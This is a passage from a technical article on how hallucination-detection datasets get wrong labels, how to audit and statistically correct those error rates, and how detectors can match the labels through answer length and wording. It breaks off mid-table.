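The correctness prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and led the judge through a series of yes-or-no questions, which might have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short correctness prompt and a long faithfulness prompt, and ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini. Kappa was 0.714 for the short correctness prompt and 0.739 for the long one, compared with 0.409 for the short faithfulness prompt and 0.305 for the long one. Changing only the criterion altered about a third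 of the labels. A more detailed correctness prompt, with rules for references such as "unknown", brought no consistent gain.

Labels that don't come from a prompted judge also depend on a criterion. Some benchmarks use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The entailment model in this study effectively applied a criterion of strict faithfulness, and it flagged 468 of the 499 clean answers.

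Other benchmarks use ROUGE-L, which scores how much wording two texts share, and label an answer hallucinated if it scores below a cut-off. With cut-offs tuned to the human labels, ROUGE-L erred in the other direction and missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations. The tuned cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.10, whereas the published benchmarks that Valjakka and colleagues surveyed used 0.3 or 0.5. At the higher cut-offs, many correct but wordy answers like the ones in this study would presumably be labelled hallucinated.

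### Removing the extra details

If true extra details cause the disagreement, deleting them should remove much of it. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled clean. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cut each answer down to the part that addressed the question, without adding or rewording anything. People then checked that the core answer was still there, and rejected two of the cuts. The remaining 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16.

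GPT-5-mini judged both versions under the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from flagged to unflagged, and four went from unflagged to flagged. One of the 45 said that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". The reference was "Melbourne".

This is good evidence that extra details cause many of the flags, because the question, the reference and the prompt all stayed the same. It doesn't explain the 32 answers that GPT-5-mini still flagged. Some may still contain a few extra details, since the people who reviewed the cuts checked only that the core answer was intact. The judge may have been wrong about others.

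### Where these results apply

The answers in this study were sincere attempts, so any hallucinations arose naturally rather than being injected. The results show how much the choice of criterion can change a judge's labels, but not how often an injection fails. The size of the effect also depends on how much true extra material the texts contain, and a generator told to write one short false answer may add very little.

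The study used the first human annotator's verdicts as the reference throughout and did not resolve the 29 disagreements, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be the annotator's. It also covers only English questions with short reference answers.

The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4 to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18 to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Disagreement was slightly higher on another 258 answers that a length limit had cut off. Longer texts make more claims, which gives two readers more chances to differ.

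Valjakka and colleagues stress that none of this makes faithfulness the wrong criterion in general. It is often right for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what that contract says, and a true remark about how such contracts usually work could mislead them. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of summaries with human labels, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of it that calls water odourless is true but still a hallucination. The correctness formula would flag this summary too, because the formula counts any contradiction of the reference, even when the reference is wrong.

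### Samples with no clear label

Some samples remain doubtful after the builder has chosen a criterion. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, describe a detector that reads a model's internal activity. To prepare its data, they had GPT-4o label 1,876 samples from HaluEval, had people review the labels, and then removed 76 samples (4%) as ambiguous:

| Reason for removal | Samples |
|---|---|
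| Missing units, such as "330" with no mention of metres | 23 |
| Different levels of detail, such as "China" and "Beijing" | 19 |
| Partly correct answers | 18 |
| GPT-4o and the human reviewer disagreed | 16 |

When an answer gives a number without a unit, whether it is correct can depend on which unit the reader assumes. If the reference gives a tower's height as 1,083 feet, the answer "330" is correct in metres but far too low in feet, and nothing in the text shows which unit applies.

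The label on a partly correct answer depends on a rule that the dataset's builder may never have written down. Suppose the clock museum closes on Mondays and Christmas Day, and an answer about when it closes mentions only Mondays. Valjakka and colleagues told their annotators not to count an incomplete answer as a hallucination unless it also contained something false. Chen, Fan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to mark incomplete answers incorrect. The museum answer would therefore be labelled clean in the first dataset and hallucinated in the second.

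HaluEval's instructions to ChatGPT listed answering too generally or too specifically as a kind of hallucination. If the right answer is "Beijing" and ChatGPT writes "China", it has followed the instructions, but the answer may still be true. The hallucination label is correct by HaluEval's definition, but a reader checking facts would call the sample a failed injection.

The rate is probably higher than 4% for longer texts. The answers in the cleaned HaluEval set averaged about five tokens, which leaves little room for borderline wording.

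FaithBench is a better guide to summaries. It contains 660, written by ten models from 66 passages. Bao and colleagues chose passages for which automatic detectors had disagreed about the summaries, so doubtful cases are much more common than in ordinary output. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspicious phrase and gave it one of three labels.

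"Unwanted" covers clear hallucinations that contradict the passage or add something that is neither supported nor factual. If the passage says only that someone ordered a pizza, "The pizza is yummy" is unwanted. "Benign" covers clear hallucinations that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports, such as "Joe Biden" when a passage from his presidency says "President Biden". "Questionable" means that people could reasonably disagree about whether the phrase is a hallucination. For example, a summary says a train ran "almost 3 hours" late when the passage says 2 hours 45 minutes.

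"Benign" roughly covers the cases where the two criteria give different results because a phrase is unfaithful but not false. "Questionable" covers cases where two readers can disagree even when they apply the same criterion.

Even these specialists found the middle labels hard to apply. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.748 for summaries labeled fully consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when benign cases joined the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third group. These figures show agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences; before that, it was sometimes as low as zero.

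The results also depend on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the ten models, hallucinated in 49% of its summaries if only unwanted cases count, 62% if questionable cases are added, and 84% if benign ones are included too. Its rank fell from fourth to joint seventh because it added more harmless background than most of the other models. All ten models are now long out of date.

### When to drop a sample and when to keep a third label

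Dropping doubtful samples makes sense when the aim is to show that something exists. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) wanted to show that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they know the right one. They initially checked for the exact wording of the stored answer, so synonyms and small variations were counted as hallucinations. A correct answer mislabelled this way could easily look like the confident errors they were trying to find.

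Simhi and colleagues responded with strict filters. One removed any answer that shared more than half its word stems with the correct answer. A rule like this also removes real errors, such as "George W. Bush" where the answer is "George H. W. Bush". That was acceptable because they needed clear cases rather than a complete set. Together the filters discarded between 10% and 45% of the hallucination examples.

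The same filters would distort an estimate of how often models hallucinate, or a test of how well detectors work, because they disproportionately discard difficult samples. A detector would look more accurate on the filtered set than it is in use. The possible error grows with the share of samples removed. Dropping 4% of a test set could change a detector's accuracy by at most about four percentage points, but if 45% are gone, the score is a poor guide to accuracy on the original set.

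It is also reasonable to drop samples with faulty source material, since no label would make them useful. Bao and colleagues cut FaithBench from 800 summaries to 660 after finding stray image captions or advertisements in some passages. The builder can often fix missing units by rewriting the question, for example to ask for a height in metres.

A third label is better when the doubt comes from the criterion. If the builder marks true additions as "benign", later users can decide how to count them, for example as hallucinations when testing a tool for contract summaries or as clean when testing a trivia chatbot. With only two labels, the builder makes that choice for them, and they cannot reverse it without rereading the texts.

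Users still have to say which choice they made. When Bao and colleagues tested detectors on FaithBench, they counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as clean, although they define a benign case as clearly a hallucination. A detector built for strict faithfulness would lose points for flagging Joe Biden's first name. Bao and colleagues reported the models' hallucination rates under three groupings of the labels. Doing the same for the detectors would have shown how much each score depended on this decision.

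The "questionable" category is more useful for scoring the disputed part of a test set separately than for training a detector, since annotators often disagree about which samples belong in it.

In a synthetic dataset, a third label can't come from the instruction. A builder who asks for a "very subtle exaggeration", as Arize did for LibreEval, doesn't know whether the result is a plain falsehood or something like "almost 3 hours" until a person or a judge reads it.

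## How to measure the disagreement

To find out how many assigned labels are wrong, someone has to read the texts, give each one a content label and compare it with the assigned label. Reading a whole dataset would take as much work as labelling it by hand, so builders usually read a random sample and use it to estimate the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 samples, 5,000 labelled hallucinated and 5,000 labelled faithful. These figures and the others given for it below are invented.

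### Reading a sample from each class

The builder first has to choose between faithfulness and factual correctness, because the error rate depends on the criterion.

The builder then draws 200 samples at random from each assigned class. A reader labels all 400 without seeing the assigned labels.

| Assigned label | Reader finds a hallucination | Reader finds none | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
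| Hallucinated (200 read) | 164 | 36 | 18% |
| Faithful (200 read) | 8 | 192 | 4% |

At 5,000 samples per class, this means about 900 failed injections and 200 missed hallucinations, which together make up 11% of the dataset. In total, 43% of samples contain a hallucination, not the 50% that the labels imply: 4,100 of those labelled hallucinated and 200 of those labelled faithful.

The builder should report the 18% and the 4% before the 11%, because the two errors have different causes and need different fixes. The two rates can also differ widely, as they did in the chatbot replies that GPT-4 rewrote for Zhang, Gangal and colleagues.

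Combining the error rates also requires weighting each by its class's share of the dataset. If the dataset had 1,000 samples labelled hallucinated and 9,000 labelled faithful, the same rates would produce 180 and 360 wrong labels, or 5.4% overall. Pooling the 400 samples that the reader checked would still give 11%, because half of them come from the hallucinated class, which makes up only a tenth of the dataset.

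### From wrong labels to flip rates

The audit measures the chance that a given assigned label is wrong. Methods that correct for noise during training, such as loss correction, usually need the flip rate instead, which is the chance that a text with a given content label received the opposite assigned label. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) call the flip rate the noise rate and the audit's figure the inverse noise rate.

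Bayes' rule converts one into the other. For clean texts:

$$P(\text{labelled hallucinated}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{labelled hallucinated})\,P(\text{labelled hallucinated})}{P(\text{clean})}=\frac{0.18\times0.50}{0.57}\approx0.158$$

For texts that contain a hallucination:

$$P(\text{labelled faithful}\mid\text{hallucinated})=\frac{0.04\times0.50}{0.43}\approx0.047$$

Counting gives the same result. Of the dataset's about 5,700 clean texts, 900 carry the label "hallucinated", which is 15.8%. Of the 4,300 texts with a hallucination, 200 carry the label "faithful", which is 4.7%.

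Confusing 18% with 15.8% would do little harm, but the two figures are close only because the classes are about the same size. If 9,000 of the 10,000 samples were labelled hallucinated and the audit found the same error rates, 1,620 of those samples would be clean, along with 960 of the 1,000 labelled faithful. The flip rate for clean texts would be 63%, and a training method given 18% instead would correct for far too little noise.

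### How many samples to read

A different draw of 200 samples would have given a slightly different error rate. The usual 95% margin for a rate *r* measured on *n* samples is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For a failure rate of 18% in 200 samples, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate of failed injections is probably between 13% and 23%. The flip rate calculated from it could be from about 12% to 20%.

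The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as the audit covers a small part of it. Reading 200 samples out of 5,000 gives a margin only 2% narrower than reading 200 out of five million.

The simple formula works badly when errors are rare. If the reader finds no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that every label is certain to be right. The bootstrap, a common way to get an interval by resampling the audited texts, has the same flaw, because resampling a sample without errors can only produce more samples without errors.

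*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares such methods in simulations and advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 samples. For a single rate, it recommends the Wilson interval, which is not centred on the observed rate and never has zero width. For the 8 missed hallucinations in 200 samples, the interval runs from 2.0% to 7.7%. The builder therefore knows that missed hallucinations are less common than failed injections, but not whether the dataset contains 100 missed hallucinations or nearly 400.

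Suppose a reader checks 100 samples and finds no errors. If 3% of the labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones in a row would be 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or a little under 5%. That is unlikely but not absurd. The rate at which the chance is exactly 5% solves

$$(1-r)^{100}=0.05$$

which gives *r* = 2.95%. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of samples. An ordinary two-sided interval is slightly more cautious and puts the upper limit at 3.6%. When inspectors found all 100 samples valid in HaluCheck's Chinese text subset, they therefore showed that invalid samples were rare, but could not rule out a rate of 3%. In a class of 5,000, that would be 150 wrong labels.

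These intervals account for random sampling but not for the reader's own mistakes, which can matter as much. The two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues disagreed almost as often as the reader and the assigned labels do in the invented dataset. Some of those 44 apparent label errors may therefore be the reader's mistakes. When several people label the same texts, statistical models such as Dawid-Skene can estimate each person's error rate.

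### What kappa adds

Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which has this formula:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, 89% in the example. The chance agreement *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often two labellers would agree if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. In the example, 50% of the dataset's labels and 43% of the reader's are "hallucinated", so by chance they would agree on "hallucinated" 21.5% of the time and on "faithful" 28.5% of the time, or 50% in total. Kappa is therefore 0.39 divided by 0.50, or 0.78.

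The kappa of 0.78 is only slightly lower than that of the two human annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues. But when a dataset has equal numbers of each assigned label, chance agreement is always 50% and kappa is one minus twice the disagreement rate, so it adds no information to the 11% disagreement rate. Kappa would also be 0.78 if the two error rates were swapped, with 4% failed injections and 18% missed hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues report false-positive and false-negative rates beside kappa because a labeller that flags too much and one that flags too little can get the same kappa.

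Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. In the table, the flip rates stay at 15.8% and 4.7%, and only the true share of hallucinations changes.

| True share of hallucinations | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 89% | 50% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 85% | 71% | 0.49 |
| 2% | 84% | 81% | 0.17 |

The flip rates, meaning the shares of clean and of hallucinated texts that get the wrong label, are the same in the first and last rows. Kappa falls because nearly all texts in the last row are clean, so two labellers who rarely flag anything would agree most of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.49 in one dataset and 0.78 in another therefore does not show that the first has a worse labelling method. Publishing the four counts behind kappa helps, because anyone can then calculate the flip rates.

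### Correcting a judge with the human sample

A judge can label the whole dataset cheaply, but it also makes mistakes. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 combine the judge's labels with a small set of human labels. Most of these papers measure how often a model answers correctly, but the same methods can measure how often labels are wrong.

Suppose the builder runs a judge on all 5,000 samples labelled hallucinated to estimate failed injections more precisely. Of the 4,800 that nobody has read, the judge marks 1,008 as clean, or 21%. Of the 200 that the reader also labelled, the judge marks 30 of the 36 clean texts as clean, along with 14 of the 164 hallucinated texts.

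The raw figure of 21% is too high. This judge wrongly labels 14 of 164 hallucinated texts as hallucination-free, so it would report 8.5% failed injections even if every injection had succeeded. It overstates any true rate below about 34% and understates any rate above that.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works backwards from the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models:

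$$\hat r=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of unread texts the judge calls clean, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of clean texts it gets right (30 of 36, or 0.833), and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of hallucinated texts it gets right (150 of 164, or 0.915). The numerator subtracts the share of texts the judge would wrongly call clean if every injection had succeeded. The denominator scales up the remainder to allow for the clean texts the judge misses. The result is 0.125 divided by 0.748, or 16.7%.

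Prediction-powered inference skips the two error rates and measures the judge's average error directly:

$$\hat r=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j-y_j)$$

For each of the *m* texts that the reader labelled, *ŷ<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge labels the text clean and *y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the reader does. The judge labelled 44 of the 200 texts clean and the reader labelled 36, so the judge overcounts by 4 percentage points. Subtracting those 4 points from 21% gives 17%.

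A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and lets the judge adjust it:

$$\hat r=\bar y+\lambda(\hat p-\hat p_m)$$

The reader's rate, *ȳ*, is 18%. The judge labeled 22% of the audited texts clean (*p̂<sub>m</sub>*) but 21% of the others, which suggests that the audit sample happened to include slightly too many failed injections. The weight *λ* sets how much to correct the estimate for this difference. At 1 the formula is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and at 0 it ignores the judge. Here the interval is narrowest when *λ* is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 17.4%.

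| Method | Estimated failed injections | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 18.0% | 5.3 |
| Judge only | 21.0% | 1.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 16.7% | 5.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 17.0% | 4.5 |
| PPI++ | 17.4% | 3.9 |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest margin but the least reliable estimate, because judging more texts does not remove its bias. The Rogan-Gladen margin is wider than the margin from using only the human labels. This is because the method uses those labels to estimate two error rates instead of one average, and dividing by 0.748 magnifies any mistake in those rates.

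Lee and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat a direct estimate from the same human labels, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples Rogan-Gladen is never more precise than prediction-powered inference, and that the two are equally precise only when the judge is perfect. The paper also tests both on real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with human labels for a tenth of the data, or about 40 to 50 votes. The 90% intervals from PPI++ spanned 27 to 30 percentage points, while those from Rogan-Gladen spanned 76 to 96, which is wide enough to give almost no information.

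One way to express the gain is the effective sample size. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, defines it as the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval without the judge. Arawjo gives a formula for it:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

*N*<sub>lab</sub> is the number of human labels, *N* the number of texts and *ρ* the correlation between judge and reader. In the example, *ρ*² is 0.48, so the 200 human labels are about as informative as 370 would be without the judge. Arawjo suggests aiming for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and regards a judge with a *ρ*² below 0.2 as not worth using. Arawjo also calls for at least 30 human labels in each group.

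### When the corrections fail

Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled texts to be a random sample of the texts whose error rate the builder wants to know. Rogan-Gladen allows the share of failed injections to differ between the two sets, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both.

Suppose the builder generates a second batch with a harder prompt and 40% of the injections fail. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would label 38.5% of the batch clean. Rogan-Gladen, using the old audit, would correctly return 40%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the old 4-point correction and return 34.5%.

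This advantage disappears if the new texts are easier or harder to judge than the old ones. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge mark biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers: the denominator of the formula, *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect marking. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but when both models shared one set of error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with an interval from 49 to 19 points less.

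PPI++ with separate human labels for each model at least got the direction right, but it estimated the gap at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value. When a judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels, whereas Rogan-Gladen divides by a number near zero.

For a synthetic dataset, this is a reason to calibrate the judge separately for each generator and each assigned class. The samples labelled hallucinated mostly contain prompted errors, while any errors in the faithful class are organic, and the judge may miss those more often. In the example, the audit of the faithful class found only 8 hallucinations. If the judge caught 6 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 93%, a range too wide for Rogan-Gladen to be much use.

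Rewriting the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on the 200 audited samples can also spoil the calibration. The judge will do better on those samples than on the other 4,800, so the correction will be too small. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the judge on separate data. Perfect agreement on the audited sample is also a problem, because prediction-powered inference then treats the judge as faultless. The suggested remedy is to add two invented disagreements, one in each direction, and disclose them in the write-up.

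The correction is still needed when judge and human labels agree well. In one condition of Arawjo's simulations, they had a kappa of 0.81, yet statistical tests on the raw verdicts falsely showed a difference between groups about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A builder who uses only a judge to compare two generators' failure rates could make the same error if the judge is more lenient towards one of them.

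### Ranking suspicious labels

Other tools are designed to find the individual labels that are wrong. Confident learning, developed by Northcutt and colleagues, uses an ordinary classifier trained on the assigned labels. For each text, the classifier predicts a label, with a probability, after training only on other parts of the dataset, so it cannot have memorised that text's assigned label.

The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that class on samples with that label. Suppose the classifier gives "faithful" an average probability of 0.8 on samples labelled faithful. If a sample labelled hallucinated gets 0.85 for "faithful" and falls below the threshold for "hallucinated", the method counts it as a likely failed injection. Separate thresholds help because a classifier may be more confident about one class than the other.

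Confident learning also estimates the noise from these counts, but it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the text. This assumption seems not to hold for synthetic hallucinations, since LibreEval's failure rate varied so much with the type of error requested. This is sample-dependent noise, where label errors are more common in some kinds of text than in others. A classifier can learn this pattern and confidently reproduce the wrong labels, and the method will then not flag them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that even in a well-known collection of photographs, the errors the method flagged did not match those that people recognised.

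An ensemble of judges can measure the disagreement without being trained on the assigned labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) averaged the verdicts of language models over several prompts. They compared the results with the existing labels for 160 samples from each of four factual consistency datasets. Two experts then reviewed every sample on which the models and the dataset disagreed, without seeing either label.

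| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Experts confirmed an error | Share of disagreements that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The confirmed error rates run from 6% to 21%. Most of these labels came from people rather than from an instruction to a generator, so the rates are weak evidence of how noisy synthetic datasets are. They do show that an ensemble can find real errors, especially when its confidence is high. Where the models gave their own answer a probability above 95%, over two thirds of the labels that differed from that answer were wrong.

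That does not mean that two thirds of the labels were wrong, or that the number of disputed labels measures the noise. The models' disagreement rate was 1.6 times the confirmed error rate in BEGIN and 3.6 times in PAWS. The confirmed rate may also be too low, because the experts did not reread the roughly 460 samples on which the models agreed with the dataset, so any mistake shared by both went uncounted. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the overall error rate would rise from 13% to nearly 17%.

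A ranking makes this worse because it is meant to put the errors at the top. Suppose a reader checks the 100 most suspicious of the 5,000 samples labelled hallucinated and finds 70 failed injections. The class then has at least 70, but the total could be 71 or 4,000. Estimating how many errors lie further down requires a random sample from the remaining 4,900.

The earlier audit contains such a sample. Of the 5,000 texts, including those the reader checked, the judge flagged 1,052 as clean. Among the audited texts, 30 of the 44 flagged were failed injections, as were 6 of the 156 not flagged. Applying these rates to the whole class gives about 717 failed injections among the flagged texts and 152 among the rest, or 869 in total (17.4%). This is the PPI++ estimate again, and Chen, Lu and colleagues show that in large samples the two calculations are equivalent for yes-or-no labels. A builder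 who corrected every error among the flagged texts would still leave about 152 failed injections in the dataset, roughly one in six.

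## How a detector can match the labels without reading for errors

Instructing a generator to hallucinate changes an answer's length and wording as well as its accuracy. Suppose a dataset asks when the Ashby Clock Museum opened, and the correct answer, written by a person, is "1931". A generator told to write a convincing false answer produces "The Ashby Clock Museum first opened to the public in 1913". This answer has the wrong year, but it is also ten words longer and written by a machine. If most pairs in the dataset differ like this, a detector can learn to flag long answers without checking them against the passage.

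These traces of the instruction remain even when the injection fails. If the generator had ended the same sentence with "1931", the answer would be true but just as long, and it would still be labeled "hallucinated". A detector that flags long answers would match that wrong label.

In the audited dataset from the previous section, 1,100 of the 10,000 labels were wrong. Suppose one detector recovers the instruction perfectly from its traces in the text, and another finds errors perfectly by reading.

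| Detector | Agreement with assigned labels | Agreement with content labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers the instruction | 100% | 89% |
| Reads for errors | 89% | 100% |

A builder who has only the assigned labels sees only the middle column, and would choose the detector that never checks a fact.

### Length and wording in HaluEval

Answer length alone predicts most of the labels in HaluEval's question-answering data. Friel and Sanyal found that hallucinated answers averaged 66 characters and correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers were under 25 characters, but only 5% of the hallucinated ones were, so a rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would agree with about 92.5% of the labels. Friel and Sanyal left HaluEval out of their own test suite partly for this reason. They describe the short answers as ordinary ChatGPT output, but those answers came from HotpotQA, so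 the correct and hallucinated answers also have different authors.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), which presents a detector that reads a model's internal activity, measured the same problem in two ways. The first was a rule that picks the shorter of the two answers to each question. It picked the correct answer 95.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pairs can't be decided by length, such as "Conservative" and "Labour Party", which both have 12 characters.

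The second was a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. Given only the answers, without the questions or knowledge passages, it reached an AUC of 0.966. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper points to authorship as another giveaway besides length. That is plausible, but a bag of words also reveals roughly how long an answer is, so this result does not separate the effect of authorship from that of length.

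### Scores on prompted and organic hallucinations

A detector trained on such data can score almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on HaluEval and on two datasets of organic hallucinations with human labels, RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. TRIVIA+ contains answers that three models wrote from supplied passages. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, with a prompt but no training.

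In the F1 scores they report, precision *P* is the share of flagged samples that carry the label "hallucinated", and recall *R* is the share of samples with that label that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The detector that reads perfectly in the invented example would have a precision of 95%, a recall of 82% and an F1 of 0.88.

| Dataset | Hallucinations | F1, prompted judge | F1, fine-tuned detector |
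|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Prompted | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | Organic | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | Organic | 0.694 | 0.663 |

Chen and colleagues trained and tested a separate detector on each dataset, so the table does not show how a detector trained on HaluEval would do on organic errors. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are. They make up half of HaluEval's samples, 35% of TRIVIA+ and, judging by the published scores, about 18% of the RAGTruth test set. If all three test sets had been half hallucinated and the detectors had made errors at the same rates, F1 would have been about 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+, so most of the gap would remain.

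HaluEval is also easier because its passages are shorter, which leaves a detector less to check. They average 344 characters, compared with about 1,300 in RAGTruth and 9,300 in TRIVIA+. Fine-tuning beat the judge by 17 points on HaluEval but by only 5 on RAGTruth, and it lost by 3 on TRIVIA+. The fine-tuned model could learn HaluEval's patterns from thousands of labelled examples, while the judge could not. Since a rule based on length alone matches more than 90% of HaluEval's labels, traces such as length probably account for much of the 17-point gain.

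### Why a near-perfect score does not show clean labels

The fine-tuned detector's 99.6% accuracy on HaluEval does not show that the labels are good. If a tenth of them were wrong, a detector that correctly judged whether each answer contained an error would score at most 90%. But a detector that instead infers which instruction the generator was given can score 100%, however many injections failed.

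Very high agreement between a detector and the labels may even be a reason for suspicion, since the two human annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues agreed with each other on only 90% of answers. However, those answers were longer and harder to judge than most of HaluEval's.

Wrong labels and revealing traces are separate problems. Replacing "a former grain store" with "an old granary" leaves a wrong label but almost no trace, because the two phrases are similar in length and style. If every label in the invented dataset were correct, but the false answers were all long and the true ones all short, a detector that measured only length would score 100%.

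Correcting the labels therefore does not remove the traces. If the builder fixed all 1,100 errors in the audited dataset, the score of the detector that recovers the instruction would fall from 100% to 89%, which many people would still consider good.

### Length is also a real signal

Wrong answers that occur naturally also tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to judge answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from three datasets. The length of a single answer predicted those judgments with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.73, averaging 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how far their meanings differ, averaged 0.773 and 0.732.

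The study suggests that a model adds context to make a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others, but it tests neither explanation. It also counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal is often longer than a two-word answer, so refusals may account for some of the effect.

A detector therefore has a legitimate reason to give length some weight, but the signal is much weaker in organic answers than in HaluEval. An AUC of 0.64 to 0.73 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen right one about two thirds of the time. In HaluEval's pairs, the wrong answer was longer about 96% of the time. A detector trained on HaluEval would therefore give length far too much weight elsewhere.

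*The Illusion of Progress* also cites HaluEval's longer hallucinated answers as evidence of a fundamental link between length and hallucination. This is weak evidence, because the hallucinated and correct answers have different authors.

### Untrained models also find prompted errors easier

Models can score high on prompted errors without having learned their traces in training. Arize tested models that had never been trained on LibreEval and reports "an average lower recall of 22.20%" on organic hallucinations than on prompted ones. The figure is almost certainly the difference in recall rather than the recall on organic hallucinations, because Arize explains that the models missed more organic errors than prompted ones.

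It's unclear whether the 22.20% fall in recall is relative or in percentage points. If recall on prompted hallucinations were 80%, a relative fall would leave 62.2%, while a fall in percentage points would leave 57.8%. The text gives neither recall figure.

These models could not have learned LibreEval's traces from its labels, so the prompted errors were probably easier to spot or belonged to easier types. Many of LibreEval's organic errors were omissions, the type the models did worst on. The reference labels may also be less reliable for organic errors, because human annotators disagreed with the council over four times as often on sincere answers. Two of the council's three members were among the models tested.

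A test set of prompted errors can still be useful for comparing untrained models. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models on HaluCheck and on organic hallucinations from other datasets. For text, the correlation between the models' accuracies on the two was 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English, but for English agent trajectories it was only 0.17. Even a strong correlation does not show whether the HaluCheck scores are too high overall.

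### Minimal edits and fluency checks

The most direct way to remove differences in length and authorship is to change as little of the correct text as possible. In FACTOR, a set of factual completion tests, each wrong option alters only one fact in a correct completion. On FACTOR's three subsets, choosing the shortest answer found the correct completion at most 5.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The below-chance score is more likely due to ties, because the rule earns nothing when two options are equally short, than to correct answers being longer, which a detector could also use to match the labels.

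Edited text can also be recognisable by its probability under a language model. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* scored each completion by the average probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave its words. On all three subsets of FACTOR, picking the most probable completion beat the paper's own detector, which had been trained on other kinds of question, by 5 to 14 points. A model that has learned a fact should assign a lower probability to the false version, so the score may reflect factual knowledge as well as traces of editing. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show a flaw in FACTOR.

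Qiu and colleagues used a related measure, perplexity, to check whether HaluCheck's edits had made the text unnatural. They calculated it with Qwen3-8B-Base. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability per token.

| Language | Hallucinated text | Clean text |
|---|---|---|
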